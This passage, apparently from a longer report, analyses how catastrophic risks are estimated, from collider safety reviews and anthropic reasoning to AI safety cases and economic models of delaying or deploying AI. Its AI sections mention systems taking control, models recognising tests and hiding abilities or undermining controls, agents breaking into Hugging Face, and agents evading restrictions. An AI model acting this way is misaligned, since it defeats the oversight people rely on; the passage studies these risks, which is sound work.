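Kent's main criticism is about what the limits mean. If a disaster would kill all six billion people then alive, the average number of deaths is its probability multiplied by six billion. The table shows this average for the limits the two teams gave for RHIC's planned ten years.

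| Evidence | Highest risk it allows | Average deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, Earth destroyed quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, Earth destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

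These are upper limits, and the true risk could well be zero. But Kent argues that a limit of 1 in 50 million isn't reassuring by itself, because multiplied by the world's population it allows up to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the panel that studied the question for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd".

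The first version of the Brookhaven review was worse. Under some assumptions, it gave upper limits on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, and said these left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, and a better calculation lowered the limits by a factor of ten. But as Kent understands it, the government had approved RHIC partly because of the original version, and Brookhaven didn't seek approval again.

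The limits are also less certain than they look, because the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the risk were as high as the stated limit. As with a test drive that ends without a crash, 95% confidence requires a limit about three times higher, so 1 in 100,000 becomes roughly 1 in 33,000.

For comparison, Kent used a British rule for nuclear waste, which allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. If the tolerated risk falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, the limit for killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He thinks it should be lower still, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Whether society should be this strict is a broader question about how to make irreversible decisions. But it is hard to dispute Kent's narrower point that the numbers physicists presented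 as reassuring were not, and that the case for RHIC depended on theory.

### A better argument for a bigger collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, raised the same fears in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) began with the cosmic-ray argument. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of some 100,000 LHC programs on Earth.

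They then dealt with the problem of speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might shoot straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow. Their answer has several layers:

1. Black holes this small should vanish almost instantly. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes lose energy as radiation, and quantum theory separately implies that one made from a pair of particles can turn back into such particles.
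2. If they don't vanish, most of them should carry an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have come to no harm.
3. If they are stable and neutral, the outcome depends on how fast they grow. On some theories they grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. On the others, cosmic rays would have made them inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and these stars would have disappeared long ago.

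No experiment has directly detected Hawking radiation, so the second and third layers of the argument matter. Each applies if the one before it fails, which makes the whole argument much stronger than any single layer.

Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which was building the collider. That doesn't show they were wrong, but Kent had recommended that people with no stake in an experiment help judge it.

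According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published a probability of disaster from black holes at the LHC, though Michelangelo Mangano, one of the collider's safety reviewers, spoke at a conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. If that number is right, the danger is negligible, but the chance that it is wrong is far greater than one in 10⁴⁰.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

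Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the disaster and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

*P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)*.

A safety report gives only *P(X|A)*, the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Readers also need to know the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is.

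Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks very good, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and even if there is a flaw the chance of disaster is only one in ten thousand. The total is

*10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷*,

or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the reviewers made their calculation a thousand times more precise, the answer would hardly change. With a one-in-a-thousand risk if the argument is flawed, as in Ord and his colleagues' own example, the total is just over one in a million.

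The formula matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. If the claimed risk is 10%, a small chance that the report is flawed makes almost no difference to the estimate.

One in a thousand may be a low guess for the chance of a flaw. One study of medical papers estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The exploding-stars argument for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

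Ord and colleagues sort flaws into three kinds. Calculations can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. A theory can be wrong or incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model, a simplified picture of the particular case, can leave out something important even when the theory and calculations are correct.

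The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1, 1954 went wrong because of a bad model. Its designers predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts who knew the stakes, and their country had already exploded dozens of nuclear devices.

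### How far the formula goes

The risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and his colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from it, and the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think assuming such a low figure without further argument would be overly bold.

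This seems too pessimistic about the LHC. A flaw in an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. If a proof that a bridge will stand contains a mistake, the bridge will usually stand anyway. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, nature would also have to work in one of a few strange ways that nobody has a consistent theory for. But 0.15% isn't absurdly high either, and it is hard to say what would justify a much lower figure. The formula is most useful for showing where the uncertainty is, and it can't produce a reliable probability when nobody knows what to put into it.

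Extra uncertainty can raise a claimed risk of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because there is almost no room below that figure. When the claimed risk is moderate, uncertainty could just as easily lower it. Ord and his colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything that nobody can prove harmless, such as dropping a pencil. *Not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. A collider is different because people have proposed specific ways in which it might end the world.

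The formula also applies to the paper itself. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and a report's one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the paper's correction to one in a million is right. The combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

They advise having other people repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments that reach the same conclusion, and having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second team plays devil's advocate and tries to show that the danger is real. Independence matters most, because if two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, both will fail in only one case in 10,000.

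### Why survival may prove little

RHIC and the LHC have both run for years, and the Earth is still here. How much does that show?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people can only ever observe that their own region of space has survived. If vacuum decay typically sterilized a region every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check the record would live in a region it had not yet reached, and would find the same clean record as if vacuum decay never happened. This affects the part of the cosmic-ray argument that concerns vacuum decay. Astronomers could see that Jupiter had turned into strange matter, but vacuum decay travels at the speed of light, so it would kill them at the moment they could first see it.

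Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extend the point to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), has a simple model of the effect. Let *P* be the chance that a huge eruption happens in some period, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. Among the histories in which humans survive, the share containing an eruption is

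*PQ/(PQ + 1 − P)*.

If eruptions happen in half of all possible histories and humans survive one eruption in ten, only about 9% of the histories with survivors include an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the true rate would badly underestimate how often eruptions happen. If nobody ever survives an eruption, the share is zero however common eruptions are.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by considering when the Earth formed. It formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen less often than about once in a billion years. Natural collisions should trigger them at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so they put the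 risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent replies in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the argument works only if a disaster can also prevent a planet from forming. An asteroid can't do that, so the frequency of asteroid impacts doesn't affect whether observers live on early or late planets. Kent is right, but vacuum decay probably can, because it would destroy the space in which the planet was going to form. Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument mainly for vacuum decay in their longer version. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural disasters might be only ten times as frequent as artificial ones, which would raise the limit a hundredfold.

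### Survival as evidence

Other critics reject the idea that a clean record is misleading. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Suppose the chance of a fatal eruption is either 1% or 50% per century, and both seem equally likely at first. Humans would have a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. Since they did survive, the safer possibility is now about 900 times as likely as the other.

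Thomas accepts that survivors will find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he calculates that the two effects cancel, which would make the observed frequency a fair guide to the true rate.

His opponents could answer that he is counting the wrong thing. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a lot of olive oil, their long lives aren't evidence that olive oil prolongs life, because the researcher chose them for being old. Thomas uses a similar example, and replies that it would be different if the researcher had chosen the ten people when they were young and all of them had reached 100. The dispute is about which of these cases humanity resembles. *Against Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas. It imagines a planet where the disaster kills nobody but sometimes turns the sky permanently from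 blue to green. People there who still saw a blue sky could reasonably take it as evidence that the disaster is rare, and it isn't obvious why this should change if the disaster killed people instead.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it hardly helps with new machines, because their records are short. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, ten years without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 30% a year. The long records are all of natural hazards, and Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limit doesn't cover disasters that become possible only once people develop a particular technology.

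### The first critical try

Advanced AI is such a technology. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years, but nature has no record of frontier models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must therefore succeed on what he calls the first critical try. The argument is about alignment, which means giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. It goes roughly like this:

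1. A weak system that has the wrong goals can't take control from people, so they can correct it and try again.
2. A strong enough system could take control, and nobody could then correct it.
3. A method that works on weak systems may fail on a strong one, partly because a system with the wrong goals has more reason to behave well while it is still weak.
4. So the first time developers apply their method to a system that could take control, it has to work.

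Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there may be a first critical try, but argues that people can learn from experiments before it. Researchers can study weaker systems, deliberately produce the failures they fear, and see which remedies work. Others who favor gradual development argue similarly, and OpenAI's case for releasing models step by step depends on this reasoning.

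The disagreement is mostly about the third premise, and the evidence so far partly supports both sides. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the failure was serious but survivable, and investigators could study it, as one would expect on Christiano's view. But some models already recognize when they are being tested, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of what they would do with a real opportunity.

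Castle Bravo suggests how both could be right. The designers had learned a great deal from years of earlier explosions, but they still got the yield wrong by a factor of two or more because a new ingredient behaved unexpectedly. Experience with weaker systems should help with whatever stays the same in stronger ones. It seems unreasonable to say that nothing will stay the same, or to be confident that everything important will.

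### A Compton number for AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who had worked on the collider question, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of a very advanced system. He named this probability the Compton constant.

The name is awkward because Bethe thought Compton made his number up. The comparison with LA-602 is awkward too, because LA-602 uses equations for how fast hot air gains and loses energy, and assumes the worst value for anything that hadn't been measured. There is no similar equation for how an AI system's goals change as it becomes more capable, and nobody knows what the worst value would be.

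*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgments. The paper also answers the worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters could justify banning anything. The probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

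This is a good reason to ask companies for an estimate, provided nobody treats it as a measurement. Giving one would at least force a company to state its assumptions. If a company answered 10%, the important question would be why it was continuing. If it answered one in a billion, Ord's formula would be especially relevant, because an argument about AI surely has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed.

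### What a safety case can do without a good theory

A developer that can't calculate the risk can still write a safety case. A safety case for a frontier model might argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would stop the model if it tried, and that it wouldn't try. As in the LHC review, each argument is meant to hold even if the others fail.

Suppose each of the three arguments has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But the evidence for all three comes largely from tests of the same model. A model that recognized those tests might hide its abilities, hold back when asked to attack the controls, and behave well throughout. If there is a 5% chance of that, the chance that all three arguments fail is at least 5%, which is 50 times as high. The layers of the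 LHC review aren't perfectly independent either, but white dwarfs don't behave differently when they are used as evidence, as a model might.

The argument from inability is the easiest to check because it needs no assumptions about the model's goals. If a model can't complete even the simpler steps of an attack when experts train and help it to do so, it probably can't complete the whole attack. This argument will stop holding once models improve enough, and the developer will then have to rely on controls and on the model's goals, where the theory is weakest.

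So developers can't honestly claim in a safety case that a strong model's risk is as low as one in a billion, or probably even one in ten thousand. They can still state each assumption openly so that outsiders can challenge it. Ord and his colleagues' suggestion of a team of devil's advocates would suit this task, as long as the team has full access to the evidence and doesn't answer to the people who want to release the model.

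They also suggest checking an argument about a rare disaster by applying the same reasoning to smaller, more common incidents. A developer could publish a prediction of how often its agents will try to get around their restrictions in the next six months, then count the attempts. If there were ten times as many as predicted, nobody should trust the same reasoning about a catastrophe. An accurate prediction would be the kind of evidence Christiano hopes for, but only about systems still too weak to take control.

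## Whether to wait or deploy when the decision cannot be reversed

Even after all the testing it can do, a company will often be unsure whether its new system is harmful. It can deploy the system anyway, deploy it to a few people, or wait for more evidence. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s and broadly agree that an irreversible decision needs a stronger reason than a reversible one. But they disagree about whether society should slow down AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harms.

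### What it is worth to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered when to develop a piece of wilderness if nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Because building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, leaving it alone for now has an extra value. The owner can still build later, and can use whatever people learn in the meantime to decide. Economists call this option value, or often quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea.

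Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace each unknown quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

An example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a country's schools are considering an AI tutor that would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, each several years long. There is a 20% chance that the tutor is harmful, say because pupils who use it never learn to reason for themselves, and in that case it also does damage of 4 per period. Benefits and damage in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. Once schools have rebuilt their lessons and exams around the tutor, they can't go back.

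The average net benefit per period is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so adopting the tutor now is worth

*0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38*.

A planner who looked only at this average would adopt it. But suppose a laboratory could find out for certain within one period whether the tutor is harmful. The schools could then wait, and adopt it only if it turned out to be safe, which would be worth

*0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72*.

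By waiting, the schools give up the 0.2 they would have gained on average in the first period. In return, they avoid a net loss of 3 in the second period if the tutor is harmful. The option value is the expected value of avoiding that loss, 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the laboratory sometimes misses a harmful tutor. If it detects one with probability *λ*, waiting is worth 0.18 + 0.54*λ*, which is more than adopting now is worth whenever *λ* is above about 37%. But if the laboratory can't detect harm, waiting is worth only 0.18, and the schools would do better to adopt the tutor at once. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, makes the same point about proposals to pause AI, arguing that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it. Anthropic's delay in training its next model meets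 at least part of this condition, since the company moved employees to safety work at the same time.

Waiting is also not worthwhile when the chance of harm is low. In this example, the schools should adopt the tutor immediately if that chance is below about 15%, even with a perfect laboratory available.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors caution in more cases than economists generally recognize, but that it may not when people strongly prefer a steady income to an uneven one. Someone who can't easily get through a year of low income may reasonably take the benefit now.

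### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology that every sector of the economy could use. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

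For a sector in which the old and new technologies start out equally productive, their rule is to adopt the new one when

*N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g₁)]*.

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and *g₁* and *g₀* are their growth rates. *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*. *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output from adopting this year. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss continues forever and includes the old technology's output and the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

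Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% chance of disaster. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that half the adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology, and that damage would range from one to five times output. They also assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that the discount rate is 4%. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Putting the same numbers into the rule gives a fuller timetable.

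| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

Adoption speeds up as people become more confident. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, a better technology should take longer to spread, for two reasons. First, they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as when a model that writes better also writes more convincing disinformation. Second, a fast-growing technology produces most of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay at the start loses only a small part of them.

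The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumed growth and discount rates, though. Damage that starts at 1 this year and grows with the technology forever is worth about 71 today if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%, because 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate. A slightly different discount rate would give a very different timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman say these values are hugely uncertain, which is a reason not to treat "60 years" as advice.

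The assumption about damage matters too. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage stays the same as the technology improves, faster growth should speed up adoption, and adoption is much faster overall. Faster growth should also speed up adoption in sectors where the damage is small compared with the output. They think many of the feared dangers of AI do grow with its abilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less clear for the tutor, since a pupil who has stopped thinking for himself isn't obviously worse off when the tutor gets better at chemistry.

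### Why companies would go faster

A company that bears only part of the damage will deploy too early. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

A tax could make the company wait as long as it should. If the damage in a sector would be four times its output and the company would bear half of it, then with the slower growth rate the tax would start at about 71% of what the sector produces with the new technology. No government is likely to impose a tax that high, and a government would need to know the damage in each sector to set it correctly.

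A single tax for all sectors needs less information, but it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. If the companies that bear the least damage are in the most dangerous sector, that sector will still adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also propose banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while leaving the others free to use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial of a single product. They show that, in their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

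### Gans's case for learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether the technology is harmful only as time passes, however few people use it. They defend this as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post on an early version of their paper, objected that adopting a technology early, especially in selected places, may help people learn about it.

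Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, builds a model around this objection, in which harm can be discovered only through use. If a share *x* of possible users gets a harmful system in the first period, the chance of discovering the harm is also *x*.

Gans compares this with lab learning, in which study alone reveals the harm. His table shows how each kind of learning changes the best first-period deployment rate, compared with having no way to learn. An optimist here is someone who would deploy without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

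| How people learn | Deployment is reversible | Deployment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

"Reversible" here means only that people can stop using the system, not that they can undo the damage it has already done.

### Gans's model with the tutor's numbers

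For the tutor, the dividing line between optimists and pessimists is a 25% chance of harm, at which the average net benefit is zero.

If the schools can drop the tutor later, they should try it everywhere at a 20% chance of harm, and even at 30%. At 30%, they lose 0.2 on average in the first period. But they then know whether the tutor is harmful, and they have a 70% chance of gaining another 0.9 by keeping it. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.43. Full deployment remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 39%.

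That is harsh on the first group of pupils, who lose far more than they gain if the tutor is harmful. Gans's planner adds up gains and losses without considering who bears them or whether those people agreed, which were van de Poel's main concerns.

If the schools can't drop the tutor, deploying to a share *x* is worth

*V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)*,

where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage, *μ* the chance of harm and *δ* the discount factor. The first part is what deployment is worth without learning. The second part is the value of learning. It is zero when *x* is 0, because nobody learns anything, and zero again when *x* is 1, because everybody is already stuck with the tutor. The best share is

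*x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]*,

up to a maximum of 1, provided that *V(x)* is then better than never deploying, which is worth zero. At a 30% chance of harm, the formula gives a share of 38%, but this would lose 0.065 on average, so the schools should not adopt the tutor at all.

The next table gives the best first-period share and its value, with the value of waiting for a perfect laboratory for comparison.

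| Chance of harm | If schools can drop the tutor | If they can't | Waiting for a perfect laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100%, worth 0.92 | 69%, worth 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 28% | 100%, worth 0.53 | 42%, worth 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 100%, worth 0.43 | 0%, worth 0 | 0.63 |

When the chance of harm is 20%, learning by use slows down an optimist, who would otherwise deploy to everyone for a value of 0.38. When it is 28%, learning by use gives a pessimist reason to deploy to 42% of pupils instead of none. This second result is the most surprising in Gans's table, but it holds only in a narrow range. A pessimist should deploy only when the chance of harm is between 25% and about 29%, and at 28% the gain is almost zero. Few people can estimate the chance of harm that precisely.

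Some formulas in Gans (2024), the January manuscript of the paper, contain errors, so anyone who wants to use them should derive them again. The limit for reversible deployment has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, but the value in the manuscript's proof implies *d* + *δb*. With the tutor's numbers, the printed formula would allow full deployment up to a 61% chance of harm instead of 39%. Full deployment at a 50% chance of harm would lose 0.55 on average. For irreversible deployment at a 20% chance of harm, the printed formula gives a share of 94%, whereas maximizing the manuscript's expression for the value gives 69%. These errors don't affect the paper's main argument, but a regulator who copied the formulas would allow too much deployment. The formulas also need to be checked against the version published in 2025.

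### What would make deployment safer to try

The difference between the reversible and irreversible columns is the value of being able to drop the tutor. At a 20% chance of harm, it is about 0.49, or half of one period's benefit. This partly answers Croy's complaint that Collingridge tells people to spend money on corrigibility without knowing whether it is worth it. To stay flexible, the schools could keep some classes on the old lessons, and a developer could run a model on its own computers instead of publishing the weights. In a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans argued that society should find ways to make AI adoption more reversible, perhaps by reforming institutions and infrastructure.

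Reducing the damage also helps. If remedial teaching cut the tutor's possible damage from 4 to 3, the best irreversible share at a 30% chance of harm would rise from zero to 59%, worth 0.28. Similarly, Gans suggests that a library could store documents now with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that later forgeries of historical records would be easy to spot. He also wants public funding for less popular types of AI, so that people have an alternative if the dominant type proves harmful. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options available.

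The best way to learn about a hazard depends on the kind of hazard. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products that behave much the same outside them, such as many drugs and building materials, but less well when a product's effect depends on how people respond. A short study of the tutor might detect that pupils lose motivation but miss the new ways of learning they develop over several years, and so delay the release of a harmless product.

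Experts can test for the risk of biological weapons in a laboratory, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth for that risk. A company can't justify releasing a system quickly to learn about its effect on unemployment if the release would also give criminals a weapon.

Gans's assumption that a trial on 1% of users has a 1% chance of discovering the harm may also be too pessimistic. On one of the learning curves that Guerreiro and colleagues allow, the same trial would have a 63% chance. At a 20% chance of harm, an irreversible trial of that size would then be worth about 0.52, which is better than Gans's 69%.

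### Where the models stop working

In both models, halving the number of users halves the damage. That is reasonable for the tutor but wrong for a system that a single criminal could use to start an epidemic. Suppose the damage is 4 in each period, however few people have the system, and the chance of harm is 20%. Giving the system to 1% of users first and everyone later would lose 0.61 on average, whereas full deployment would gain 0.38 and waiting for the perfect laboratory would gain 0.72. The small trial does worst because its first period has the full risk but only a hundredth of the benefit.

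Harm that appears late can also make a system seem safer than it is. On Gans's assumptions, if 69% of pupils use the tutor for a period and nobody finds any harm, the chance that it is harmful falls from 20% to about 7%. But if the harm takes longer than that period to appear, the chance should stay at 20%. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would also be misled, because in their model a disaster is as likely in the first year as in any later one.

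Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so learning by use would have no value. The decision would depend on how bad one thinks extinction is and on a probability that has to come from theory. Acemoglu and Lensman point to work by the economist Chad Jones, who finds that whether to use an AI that might cause extinction depends crucially on how averse people are to risk, though the planner in their own model is risk-neutral.

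Neither model includes a rival. Marginal Revolution raised the possibility that a nation with "less aligned" values will go ahead while others wait. If the rival's system would do the same damage to everyone, waiting gives up the benefit without avoiding the harm. This is a serious objection to one country waiting alone, but a weaker one if the rival would also slow down or if the damage would fall mostly on the country that deploys.

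### Three versions of the precautionary principle

All these calculations also need a probability of harm. In the tutor's case, raising it from 14% to 30% changes the decision from deploying to everyone to deploying to nobody. When nobody can estimate the probability even roughly, many people turn to the precautionary principle, but they mean different things by it.

**The weak version** of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This only removes an excuse for doing nothing. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company couldn't resist a cheap safety rule merely because nobody had proved the danger, but the regulator would still have to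 decide which rule to choose.

**The strong version** of the precautionary principle, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argues against it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Some advocates add that the maker must prove its product safe. No robotaxi company could have proved this for deaths before its cars were on the road, because it would have needed too many miles of test driving.

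**The catastrophic-harm version** applies only when the worst outcome is terrible. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), bases it on the maximin rule, under which people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Drawing on John Rawls, he limits the rule to cases that meet these conditions:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
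2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.

He adds that the threats must be realistic ones.

The tutor example shows why maximin needs limits. At worst, irreversible deployment loses 5.7 over the two periods and waiting for the laboratory yields zero. Schools following maximin would therefore wait even if the chance of harm were one in a thousand, when deploying is worth 1.89 on average and waiting only 0.90. But Gardiner's conditions for using maximin don't hold in that case, because the schools have a probability of harm and care about the benefit, so he wouldn't apply it.

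### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Allowing robotaxis might kill somebody, but so might banning them, since human drivers crash more often than Waymo's cars. A regulator who must prevent every possible death therefore can't allow the cars or ban them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks, usually new and vivid ones, and ignore the others.

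He is right about the strong version as he states it. Defenders of precaution reply that a more careful version avoids the problem. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), argues that anyone applying the principle has to specify how severe a harm must be, and how much evidence of it is needed, to justify a precaution, and then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If the standard rules out the precaution too, it needs tightening. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers those with smaller drawbacks.

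This works well for some decisions. For example, the standard might be that an action could credibly cause a disaster nobody could contain. Publishing the weights of a model that can help build biological weapons may meet that standard, while keeping them private usually won't, so the principle would clearly recommend keeping them private. But somebody might argue that defenders need the weights to prepare for an attack that is coming anyway. If that danger is equally credible and equally bad, the principle can't decide between the two options, and people have to compare the risks. Steel's reply therefore makes the principle consistent, but how much guidance the principle gives depends on the facts.

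Sunstein himself accepts narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. His reason in the irreversible case is option value, meaning that it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open, as it was with the tutor's first-period benefit. He and his opponents disagree less on this point than their language suggests.

### Most new technologies do no irreversible damage

People who favor permitting new technologies by default often argue that most new technologies have done no irreversible damage. This is a good argument for permitting the average machine. A regulator who delayed every new vacuum cleaner until a perfect laboratory could test it would do far more harm than good. Similarly, if the tutor had only a 5% chance of being harmful, adopting it immediately would be worth 1.52, compared with 0.86 for waiting.

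It is a much weaker argument about a machine with a known way of causing great harm. The chance of harm at which waiting becomes better depends on the damage:

*μ = b / [d + δ(d − b)]*.

When the damage is 4 this is about 15%, but when it is 100 it is about 0.5%. The record of ordinary technologies might support a claim that 95% of them are harmless, but that would be far from enough when the damage is 100. Most of those technologies also couldn't copy themselves or break into other companies' computers. Once a developer's own tests show that a model can do such things, the record of vacuum cleaners and dishwashers is weak evidence of whether the model is safe.

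### Grave risks of unknown probability

The hardest cases are those where the possible outcome is very bad and there is no usable estimate of its probability. De Luca-Baratta discusses such risks in both AI and social robots, which are built to interact with people socially, for example as companions. The decision to wait or deploy may differ between the two.

Suppose a company sells a robot companion for toddlers. Nobody knows how growing up with one affects a child's ability to form friendships, and the child can't repeat those years. There are plenty of other toys, so most parents would lose little by waiting. Gardiner's conditions come close to being met, at least for the child, and a long-running study of a few families would be better than a quick national launch. Suppose instead that a different robot lifts a disabled man out of bed, and he has no carer. The risk of a fall is also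 grave, but he would lose a great deal by waiting, so his case fails the second condition. He and his doctor should compare the risks of using the robot with those of staying in bed.

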